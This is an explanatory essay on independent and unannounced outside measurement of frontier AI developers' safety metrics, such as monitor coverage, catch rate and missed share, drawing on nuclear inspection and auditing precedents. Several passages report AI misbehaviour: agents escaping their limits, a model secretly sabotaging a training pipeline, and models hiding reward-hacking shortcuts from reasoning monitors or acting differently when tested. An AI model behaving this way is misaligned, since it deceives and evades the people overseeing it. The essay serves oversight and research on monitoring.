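# Independent and Unannounced Measurement of AI Developers' Risk Metrics

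## What is measured, and what goes wrong when developers measure it themselves

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish figures about the safety of their systems. A company may report how often a model cheated in a test, or how much of the work of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code) passes through monitoring software. These figures are indirect measures of the risk that people lose control of the systems, which nobody can measure directly. The company that publishes a figure has usually produced it too. Proposals for independent measurement would give some or all of this work to people outside the company. Nuclear power, banking and food production have long had outside inspectors who are permanently on site or arrive unannounced. The idea is new in AI, and the first trials inside a developer's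 offices took place in 2026.

The figures matter more as the companies hand more of their work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026, and calculates from the company's reports that people look at no more than about one in a million of the agents' transcripts. Everything known about the rest comes from automated monitors, so the quality of those monitors is a large part of what an outsider would want to measure.

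### A harm that nobody can count

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines it in terms closer to engineering, as the point when people can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" AI's changes to a company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

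Loss of control is hard to measure statistically. It has not happened in its full form, and a few years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence about the chance of one next year. No one can provoke it as an experiment either. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) states that it "cannot be safely observed" and uses contained scenarios instead, such as a model pursuing a hidden goal while giving obedient answers, or several systems cooperating to get around a restriction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a research report devoted to the subject, declines to put a number on its likelihood. According to Pistillo and colleagues, smaller incidents, in which agents escaped their limits but people could still contain the damage, occurred at all the leading companies in 2026. These incidents can be counted, but only if someone noticed them.

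### How nuclear regulators handle the same difficulty

A reactor accident that kills members of the public is also too rare and too severe to measure by counting, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote its safety goals in terms of deaths. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and an NRC policy paper gives a parallel limit for cancer. To test a plant against these goals, an analyst must estimate how the machinery might fail, how much radioactive material would get out, where the wind would take it, how fast people would leave and how many would die. Each estimate adds uncertainty, and the later ones depend more on the site than on the reactor.

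So the analysts estimate how often events earlier in the chain happen. Core damage frequency is the estimated rate, per reactor per year, of accidents in which the core loses its cooling and is severely damaged. Large early release frequency is the same estimate for accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. The benchmarks are 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. A hundred reactors at the core damage benchmark would average one damaged core per century. EPRI, a research institute of the electricity industry, describes core damage as the stand-in for later cancer deaths and large early release as the stand-in for prompt deaths. Regulators use the terms "risk metric" and "surrogate" for a quantity like these, which people can estimate and use in place of a harm they cannot count.

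The regulators took years to choose a surrogate. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, lists the rules set by the agency's advisers. A surrogate should agree with the goal above it, be simpler than that goal, and not be so strict that it amounts to a new policy. The 1986 policy's proposed limit of one "large release" per million reactor-years broke the last rule. Staff tried for years to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and the Commission let them drop it.

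Regulators have also been cautious about relying on the surviving metrics. In 1990 the Commission judged the estimates too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) describes how the metrics informed decisions for decades without being binding, and a draft rule that would make them binding for new reactor types. The advisers also noted that the methods mostly assess how engineers designed a plant and only slightly account for how well its staff run it, a limitation that applies fairly well to AI.

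Only half of this method is available for AI. Developers can estimate how often intermediate events happen, but nobody can say how many unnoticed acts of sabotage by an agent would lead to one loss of control. A nuclear engineer can at least trace a path from a damaged core to a dose of radiation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that some authors think classic probabilistic methods, and methods built on the failure of single components, cannot apply to loss of control at all. That objection seems strong against converting an AI metric into a probability of catastrophe. It has less force against using the metric to check whether a company's safeguards are better or worse than they were last quarter.

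### Candidate metrics for AI

Two of the candidate metrics apply to monitors, the software or staff that review what agents do and flag harmful behaviour. Coverage is the share of AI activity that a monitor sees, and the catch rate is the share of harmful actions it flags among those it sees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside evaluators to examine both, and notes that developers do not disclose what fraction of activity they monitor.

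A third candidate is the rate of covert misbehaviour in tests. Researchers repeatedly put a model in a situation where it could cheat or sabotage, and count how often it does. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports such tests on models from several developers, with frequency estimates. In one case, a Google model secretly undermined a training pipeline in an experiment it objected to. A fourth candidate is the time it takes someone to notice that an agent has escaped its limits. This metric fits the engineering definition of loss of control quoted above, which depends on whether people can still act within a certain time.

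The coverage and catch rate of a monitor combine into a single figure that is useful for thinking about all the arrangements for outside measurement, the share of serious agent misbehaviour that goes unflagged:

missed share = 1 − (coverage × catch rate)

If misbehaviour is spread evenly across activity, the share a monitor flags is its coverage multiplied by the share it catches of what it covers. A monitor that covers half of all activity and catches half of the misbehaviour in it therefore misses three quarters of the total. The missed share can never fall below 1 minus coverage, even if the monitor catches everything it covers. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI incidents, notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two cases that the company reported. On the same assumption, a perfect monitor would still have missed 80% of the misbehaviour in those runs.

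Strictly, the formula requires the share of *misbehaviour* that happens in view of a monitor. This equals coverage only if agents misbehave as often in view as out of it, and an agent that can tell where the monitors are might misbehave less often in view. The formula also leaves out what happens after a flag is raised. Pistillo and colleagues propose a broader measure, "end-to-end detection efficacy", which includes failures by the people who review flags. At Anthropic, by their account, monitors raise about 100,000 flags a week and staff read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, after software has filtered and summarised them, so a lot of misbehaviour can be flagged without staff ever seeing it.

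### Two ways for the number to go wrong

Suppose a developer announces that its missed share has fallen from 30% to 10%. An accurate count might have given a different figure, or the figure might be accurate while the danger is as large as before. These failures have different remedies, and distinguishing them clarifies much of the argument over outside measurement.

Misreporting, which need not be dishonest, is anything that makes the published figure differ from the true one, whether through selective data, weak tests or omitted results. *Deviant Machines* attributes it to the fact that the company running the agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing of disclosure. The study borrows the term "dark figure" from criminology, where it means the offences that never enter the official statistics. Anthropic's first scan of its own records, for instance, missed one of four incidents.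 Transluce, a research organisation, built a separate dataset from public traces that the developer did not control, which moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. A time to notice calculated from the earlier public record would have been wrong by at least two months.

None of this proves that a developer falsified anything, but outside readers have no way to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares the present arrangement to companies "checking their own homework" and points out that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. Comparing companies does not help much either, because each one chooses its own metrics and when to report them. A test can also be weak without anybody knowing. Pistillo and colleagues mention a model that researchers had deliberately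 trained to be misaligned, which standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish from ordinary production models. A developer that published every result from those evaluations would still have misinformed the public.

Goodhart pressure is the tendency of a metric to stop tracking what it stood for once people are judged on it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed the pattern in British monetary policy. In this case the figure is correct, but the system has changed in a way that improves the figure without changing the risk. This would be easy to do with the missed share, even by accident. A company could extend its monitors to a lot of harmless activity, such as agents formatting documents, and coverage would rise even though the monitors covered no additional sabotage.

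In AI, the pressure can act on the model as well as on the staff, because training also judges the model on a number. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave Google's account of a case in October 2026. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read that reasoning for signs of cheating. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a short passage with the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, cheating vocabulary in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

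A monitor that read all of the reasoning and flagged every shortcut the model mentioned would miss 11.2% of shortcuts at the start of the run and 36.4% at the end, about three times the share. Meanwhile, mentions of cheating fell by more than half, so a manager who watched only that number would conclude that the training was going very well.

This was a small run, not part of any production model, and the exact sizes probably mean little. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a related result from an attempt to reproduce earlier experiments with openly available models. Models trained with a common penalty that keeps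 outputs close to what they were before training learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Runs without the penalty showed more misbehaviour of other kinds, so it is not obvious that a developer should avoid it. But the penalty was not aimed at the reasoning, which suggests that a training choice made for unrelated reasons can remove the evidence a monitor relies on.

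### What an outsider can and cannot fix

Outside measurement directly addresses misreporting. A developer's figure can be wrong because the developer controls the record, the labels and the timing of publication. An outside measurer takes over all three by drawing a sample from the raw logs, labeling it and publishing the result whatever it is.

The case for independent measurement is weaker when the problem is Goodhart pressure. An outsider who counted the same words in Google's training run would have found the same 61% fall and published it in good faith. Google's own staff found the problem by comparing that count with a second indicator, signs of cheating in the finished solutions, which the model could not improve merely by changing how it talked. The remedy is therefore to measure something different. An outside measurer helps mainly because they have less reason to be content with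 the flattering measurement and can keep the developer from knowing which indicator will count.

That advantage wears off once an outside figure carries consequences and the same test comes round every quarter, because companies will prepare for it as they would for any other target. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask that audit criteria be protected against gaming. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, as Pistillo and colleagues stress. This evaluation awareness can spoil an outsider's test as thoroughly as the developer's own. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because a reactor core behaves the same whoever is watching.

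Some of the remaining problems depend on how the outside measurer works. "Independent", "unannounced" and "embedded" are often used together, but they describe three separate properties. An independent measurer is not part of the developer and does not need its approval for the result. A measurement is unannounced if the developer does not learn the time or the target in advance. An embedded measurer is continuously present. Charnock and colleagues treat these as separate design choices, and real arrangements combine them in different ways. The yearly outside audit that Illinois's SB 315 requires of large frontier developers is independent but neither unannounced nor embedded. When a company's own security team attacks the monitors without warning the people who run them, the test is unannounced but not independent. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant is independent and embedded, and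 everyone on the site knows the inspector is there, though they may not know which record the inspector will open next.

Each property addresses a different weakness. Independence guards against misreporting. Surprise makes it harder for staff to prepare for a test, but its effect on the model depends on whether the test looks like ordinary work. Presence helps keep the figures current, which is why Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment. An older figure may describe models and monitors that the company has since replaced.

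Outside work also differs in depth. For the missed share, the shallowest version is to review the developer's number by reading the report, asking how the staff arrived at the number and judging whether the conclusion follows. A reviewer can catch bad reasoning this way, but has to trust the data. A measurer who reruns the developer's test on a sample the developer did not pick can also catch selective data and counting errors. If the test cases are too easy, though, the rerun will also produce a catch rate that is too high. Only a measurer who designs a new test can find that out, but the new figure is hard to compare with the old ones or with those of other companies.

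People who work on this disagree about how deeply outsiders should investigate. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be free to define metrics, not just validate the ones a company has chosen. They grade audits on four levels of assurance by how much the auditor must take on trust. The top level would rule out serious deception by the company, but they think the upper two levels are not yet feasible. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research group Redwood Research, separates analysing evidence from generating facts and doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills differ. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done both at Anthropic: it reviewed the company's report on sabotage risk, and one of its staff attacked the company's monitors and found weaknesses. Shlegeris suspects that in the period of greatest risk outsiders should generate only a small part of the relevant facts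 and take the rest from the company. If he is right, it matters a great deal which facts outsiders measure. The missed share is a good candidate because the developer has the most control over it and the most to gain from a low figure.

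## Who chooses, pays and edits the outside measurer

An outside measurer can still depend on the developer it measures. The developer may choose the measurer, pay for the work or control the published text, and it can give up one of these powers while keeping the others. METR and the consulting firm Accenture are both called independent evaluators. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models.

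The best evidence on how much selection and payment matter comes from pollution control in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, requires plants that could pollute badly to submit an environmental audit every year. A private auditor visits the plant, samples its chimney emissions and waste water, and reports the readings to the state's pollution regulator. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors could expect to lose a plant's business if they reported a violation, and they had little to fear from falsely reporting compliance because nobody routinely repeated their measurements.

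Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. About half of them, picked by lottery, moved to a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant had no say in the matter.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of from the plant. It was a fixed sum, meant to cover the cost of real sampling plus a modest profit.
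- Other engineers carried out back-checks. They visited a random selection of plants after the auditor had been there and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors, whose reports greatly understated pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many of them chose a safe number instead of measuring.

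Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the pool than for the plants that had hired them. So the improvement came from the change in incentives, not from the pool attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. This effect was much smaller than the effect on the reports. The experiment did not change the pollution limits or the penalties for breaking them, so plants most likely cut emissions because they expected the regulator to act on readings it could now believe. Most AI developers today have no regulator that can act on a bad reading, so accurate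 reports might change their behaviour less.

The results can't be attributed to any single part of the package, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. The accuracy bonus started a year later, but for all the pool's auditors at once, so any comparison with the first year also includes the effects of other changes, such as auditors learning that the back-checks were real. The parts probably depend on each other. Random assignment removes an auditor's reason to please the plant but gives no reason to sample carefully, which takes time and money. Back-checks provide that reason, but on their own they would leave auditors under conflicting pressure from the client and the checker.

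Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audit scheme in 2015. Copying the whole package in AI would be harder. A particulate reading has a true value that a second engineer can check soon afterwards, but a monitor's catch rate depends on which attacks the tester thought of, so two competent, honest measurers can get different answers. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors who could do each other's work, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier AI developer's monitoring.

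### Ratings paid for by the borrower

Bond ratings are the best-known case of this kind of arrangement going wrong. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers whose bonds they rated.

Moody's began charging corporate issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After the switch, Standard & Poor's raised its ratings and the difference disappeared. It did so only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where an agency has the most to gain from being generous.

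A change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings, so the comparison with Moody's addresses much of the concern that the result reflects the turbulence borrowers faced in the mid-1970s. The evidence is still observational, though.

The agencies always had full control over what they published, but issuers could put pressure on them by choosing which agency to hire. This pressure grew worse in the market for mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers there could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most favourable one, and the public never saw the rejected opinions. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to such securities, as the researchers had assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law only ordered a study, and issuers still choose their agencies.

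### Choosing the measurer

AI developers nearly always choose their own outside measurer. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, describes how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". Charnock and colleagues quote similar wording from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to be audited but still lets them choose the auditor, since it requires them to "retain" a third party, as Gujarat's plants did.

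Besides choosing the measurer, a developer may control when a review happens and what it covers. Charnock and colleagues warn that where reviews happen at a developer's discretion, the company may commission them when it expects a good result. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined a security incident at OpenAI, the company set the range of dates that METR could investigate. OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes were out of scope. There may have been good practical reasons for this, as the work was urgent and OpenAI was still investigating. But the same power over a risk metric would matter a lot, because a developer that decides which of its monitors an outsider may test can improve the published missed share without altering any figures.

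A public body could instead do the measuring or appoint the measurer. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in high-risk American industries. Public bodies did more of the work where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive or a company's claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, they help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only oversees them.

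For AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms, under public oversight, could audit governance and security and run tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. These firms might be appointed from a pool according to their expertise. This division of labour is sensible, but their study describes how other industries organise their audits and does not measure which arrangement catches more wrongdoing. The Gujarat study provides much better evidence on that question.

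It may not matter much that evaluators appointed for their expertise would not be chosen at random. So few are qualified that a lottery would often make little difference, and the lottery in Gujarat was useful because an auditor's verdict could not affect whether the same plant hired that auditor again. Any body that appoints evaluators without consulting the developer could achieve this, provided the developer cannot quietly object to a harsh evaluator the following year.

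Governments have interests of their own, even though they are the obvious bodies to make the appointments. In 2025, for example, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, point out that the US executive branch buys AI from the companies it tests, and controls the export licences and antitrust cases that affect them. They particularly fear that an administration could have a model secretly trained to favour it, and would then have no reason to look for such training. They want Congress to set up a technical team outside the executive branch.

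This argument has less force for a metric like the missed share, because a government that uses a company's AI agents would generally want to know if the company's monitors miss sabotage. But an administration eager for rapid AI development might prefer not to publish a bad figure. An appointing body with some legal independence from ministers or the White House would help with that too.

The European Union has not settled the matter either. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on what independence and qualifications to require of outside evaluators under its code of practice for the most powerful models.

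### Paying the measurer

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's criteria for evaluators. They need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They also need independence, meaning they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

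Accenture does not easily meet the second criterion. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the firm directly to attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test its safeguards. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it acknowledged the funding problem and said it would prefer pooled or government funding, but that neither exists yet. That is a fair excuse for the direct payment but not for the other relationship, since pooled funding would leave Accenture just as reliant on Anthropic's product.

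The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has proposed minimum conditions for work of this kind, which Charnock and colleagues adopt. The conditions require evaluators to keep full editorial control, to disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and to avoid significant commercial ties with the developer and any payment or other reward that depends on the assessment's outcome.

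The ban on outcome-contingent pay is easy to accept but probably does little by itself. A plant in Gujarat did not need to promise its auditor a bonus for a clean report, because the auditor already knew that next year's contract depended on one. The ban should exempt the kind of bonus that researchers introduced in Gujarat, which rewarded auditors when their reports agreed with a second measurement, whatever the client wanted. Nobody can pay AI evaluators this way until someone back-checks their results.

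Pooled funding would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one company. Under a plan published by Tech Policy Press, frontier developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum collecting the first contributions. This would improve on direct payment, but the Forum belongs to the developers. If it also decided which evaluators received money, an evaluator with a reputation for harsh reports could lose the whole industry's support at once, which is arguably worse than losing one client. In Gujarat, by contrast, the plants had no role in running the pool. Stein and colleagues suggest a mixture of public money and industry fees, which would work similarly if a public body distributed both.

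### Personal conflicts

Evaluators may also hope to work for the developer one day, or may have friends there. A cooling-off period addresses the first problem by making evaluators wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed or at one of its competitors. Charnock and colleagues note that American rules already impose such periods in nuclear power, bank supervision and auditing. They also discuss rotating evaluators between reviews, as regulators do with resident inspectors.

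Charnock and colleagues rely mainly on disclosure to deal with friendships and past employment. American audit firms must describe in writing, before they accept a client and every year afterwards, any relationship that someone might reasonably think affects their independence. Disclosure is more practical than exclusion because few people understand frontier AI systems well enough to test them, and a rule against anyone with past connections to a developer would shut out too many of them. Cooling-off periods also reduce the number of available testers, because they make evaluation a less attractive career.

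Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the standards of accounting should apply in full and that METR would fail them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

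Gyges is right that disclosure does not remove a conflict. A reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at Anthropic still does not know how far to discount their report. The Gujarat results give some reason to change evaluators' terms of engagement first, since the same auditors became far more truthful under different terms. But the experiment did not test the effect of friendship, and the auditors did not come from the same small social world as the plant managers.

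### Depending on access

An evaluator can refuse payment and still depend on the developer, as METR does. METR took no money from OpenAI for the incident investigation, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to run the analysis. It also needs a developer's permission for access to the company. Gyges emphasises that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has there at any time.

METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its work relies on "strong working relationships" with companies and that this had affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. During the OpenAI investigation,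 METR knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this also influenced its drafting. METR stood by its conclusions in both the risk report and the investigation.

None of these decisions looks outrageous by itself, since dropping a claim that is hard to defend is good practice. But all the pressure runs in the same direction, and a reader cannot tell how large the combined effect was. The same mechanism distorted the audits in Gujarat, though there the pressure came from the fee rather than from access. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central pool would not remove this pressure as long as the developer could still refuse access to the assigned evaluator. Removing it would require a right of access, set by contract or law, that the developer cannot revoke.

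In the meantime, an evaluator can protect itself by also doing other work. Buck Shlegeris observes that Redwood Research is less exposed than organisations whose main work is assessing developers. Redwood would regret it if the companies cut off official relations, but it would survive. Such an evaluator is freer to be blunt, but it probably also sees less from the inside, because its work does not require a permanent relationship with any developer.

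### Editing the report

Developers can influence a published report in several ways. A redaction right lets a developer remove particular facts. An exit clause lets it withdraw and so prevent publication of the findings about it. Editorial control means deciding the report's conclusions and wording, and an evaluator can have full editorial control even when the developer may redact. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has exercised editorial control by publishing its own reports, independently of the developers, on models it assessed before release.

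Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the evaluator editorial control and the developer a narrow right to redact. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed similar limits. The developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator could then state whether any of the removed material affected the conclusions.

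"Commercially sensitive" can be read broadly enough to cover a poor catch rate, since customers might leave if they knew about it. The rule about unfavourable findings is meant to prevent this reading, but somebody has to apply it when the two sides disagree. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements next to the findings, so that readers can at least see there was a dispute.

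METR's actual terms were looser than this. The four companies received a draft of the Frontier Risk Report one week before publication but had no right to approve the text, an improvement on earlier arrangements in which METR had to submit some reports for approval. However, they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting detail was left out without any note. A company could also withdraw without public disclosure until it had approved the use of its non-public information.

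The silent exit is the most worrying of these terms for anyone who wants comparable risk metrics. Suppose an evaluator examines ten developers and the three with poor monitoring withdraw. Readers see seven decent results and do not know that three are missing. Issuers could hide unwelcome opinions of their mortgage securities in much the same way. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report know that four companies took part, but the terms give them no way to know whether a fifth began and withdrew.

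An exit clause does less damage if the withdrawal is public. In the version Charnock and colleagues discuss, a developer could block the findings, but the evaluator would still disclose the engagement, its purpose and its dates. Readers of the imaginary report would see seven results and three gaps, and many would assume the worst about the gaps, so a company with a mediocre result would do better to let it appear.

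This only works if people do assume the worst, and doing so has a drawback. Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers on safety. It gave Google a low security score partly because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible. Marking companies down for secrecy gives them a reason to disclose more, but it also makes the evaluator easier to dismiss, particularly for employees who know that things are better than the score implies.

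For the OpenAI investigation, the company agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and general terms of the engagement. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides negotiated wording to describe the redactions, and the report opened with a statement of whether anything important had been removed without a description. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR corrected it and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In its private report to the company, METR quoted more than 100 passages of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

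So METR's protection was mostly a right to tell readers about redactions, with few limits on what could be redacted. The Anthropic assessment in November 2026 tested that protection further. In October, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) had reported that the company would have no veto over the conclusions of the METR staff working in its offices. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

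In a companion piece published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company with a veto might well have blocked that second conclusion. The redaction right did not stop METR from publishing its disagreement, but it made it harder for readers to judge which side had the better argument.

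### The case for redaction, and the reply

Developers have reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution is to show evaluators a great deal and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It said its November redactions targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is partly commercial, but anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should also hesitate to publish information that could speed it up. A developer with no right to redact might also give fewer outsiders access, which could leave the public with less evidence than a heavily redacted report provides.

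Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because nobody has settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control. Ajeya Cotra took part in METR's OpenAI investigation but was giving a personal view. Outsiders have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they should not also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and developers find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

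Cotra accepts that companies will redact some things to protect intellectual property, but this position still conflicts directly with Anthropic's. Cotra argues that openness would help competitors learn about each other's alignment and monitoring in enough detail to copy them, while Anthropic wants to prevent competitors from learning things that speed them up. It is hard to satisfy both because safety methods are not easy to separate from methods for building stronger models, since a technique for training a model to behave well is often useful for training it in general.

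The conflict is milder for risk metrics than for METR's November subject, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Evidence on that subject comes close to describing how the company gets ahead of its competitors, while a monitor's coverage and catch rate reveal very little about how to train a model. A detailed breakdown might show an attacker, or a misbehaving agent that could read it, which kinds of action go unnoticed, so there is a good case for withholding it or publishing it after the company has fixed the problem. Publishing the overall figure is much less risky.

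Publishing the figure also avoids what Shlegeris calls, without meaning it as an insult, "evidence-laundering", in which a report's conclusions rest on private facts that it does not state. An example would be "Based on what we saw, monitoring is adequate." The term does not cover reporting a plain fact that readers cannot check, such as "We planted 200 harmful actions in a random sample of agent activity and the monitors flagged 130." Given that figure, readers could decide for themselves whether 65% was good enough. They would still have to trust the measurer's honesty, but a second measurer with access to the same records could test that with a back-check.

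## Inspectors with a permanent place inside the company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant. They work there full time, have access to the operator's records, and report to the agency. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators a similar position, so what resident inspectors do and what they have missed are relevant here.

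The NRC first authorised resident inspectors in 1977, when inspectors mostly worked from regional offices and travelled to the plants. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 exposed the drawbacks of that arrangement. The operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor, and the first NRC inspectors to reach them had to come from an office near Philadelphia. The NRC then expanded the programme, and Charnock and colleagues note that each plant now has at least two residents.

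Federal regulations require the operator to give resident inspectors an office and immediate access to the plant, "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Residents read control-room logs, attend the operator's meetings, watch tests and repairs, and walk around looking at equipment. Staff must not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. The regional office supervises the residents and sends specialists in areas such as radiation protection. The NRC has long limited a resident's stay at one plant to seven years.

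### How the NRC checks an operator's figures

Residents don't calculate a plant's safety figures. The operator does that, and the residents check its work. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC introduced in 2000, each plant reports a set of performance indicators every quarter. One of them is the rate of unplanned scrams, or sudden shutdowns of the reactor:

scram rate = 7,000 × (unplanned scrams in the past four quarters ÷ hours the reactor ran in those quarters)

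Most reactors run for roughly 7,000 hours in a year, so the result is close to a yearly count. A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours and had two scrams scores 1.75. The figure goes through these steps:

1. The industry's trade body publishes a manual that defines what counts as an unplanned scram, and the NRC endorses it. If an operator and an inspector disagree about a case, NRC and industry staff settle it together and add the answer to the guidance.
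2. The operator counts scrams from its own records, calculates the rate and sends it to the NRC about three weeks after the quarter ends. Reporting is formally voluntary, but an operator that refused would face more inspections.
3. The NRC publishes the rate with a colour. Up to 3 is green, above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red.
4. About once a year for each indicator, an inspector goes back to the control-room logs and event reports and checks whether the operator counted everything it should have.
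5. If the figure is wrong, the operator has to correct it. The NRC can also penalise the operator, because the law requires it to give the agency complete and accurate information.
6. The NRC combines the colours with its inspectors' own findings to decide how much additional inspection the plant needs.

This system of verification is the closest working model for AI risk metrics. Operators compute the scram rate themselves, and the NRC relies on them to count properly when they know that somebody with access to the logs may recount. This is much cheaper than having inspectors count everything.

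The method suits scrams partly because a scram is hard to hide. The plant stops supplying electricity, and its instruments record the event. A monitor's coverage is also hard to hide, because the developer's systems can log how much work the agents do and how much of it the monitors read, and an outsider can check the coverage figure by recounting a sample.

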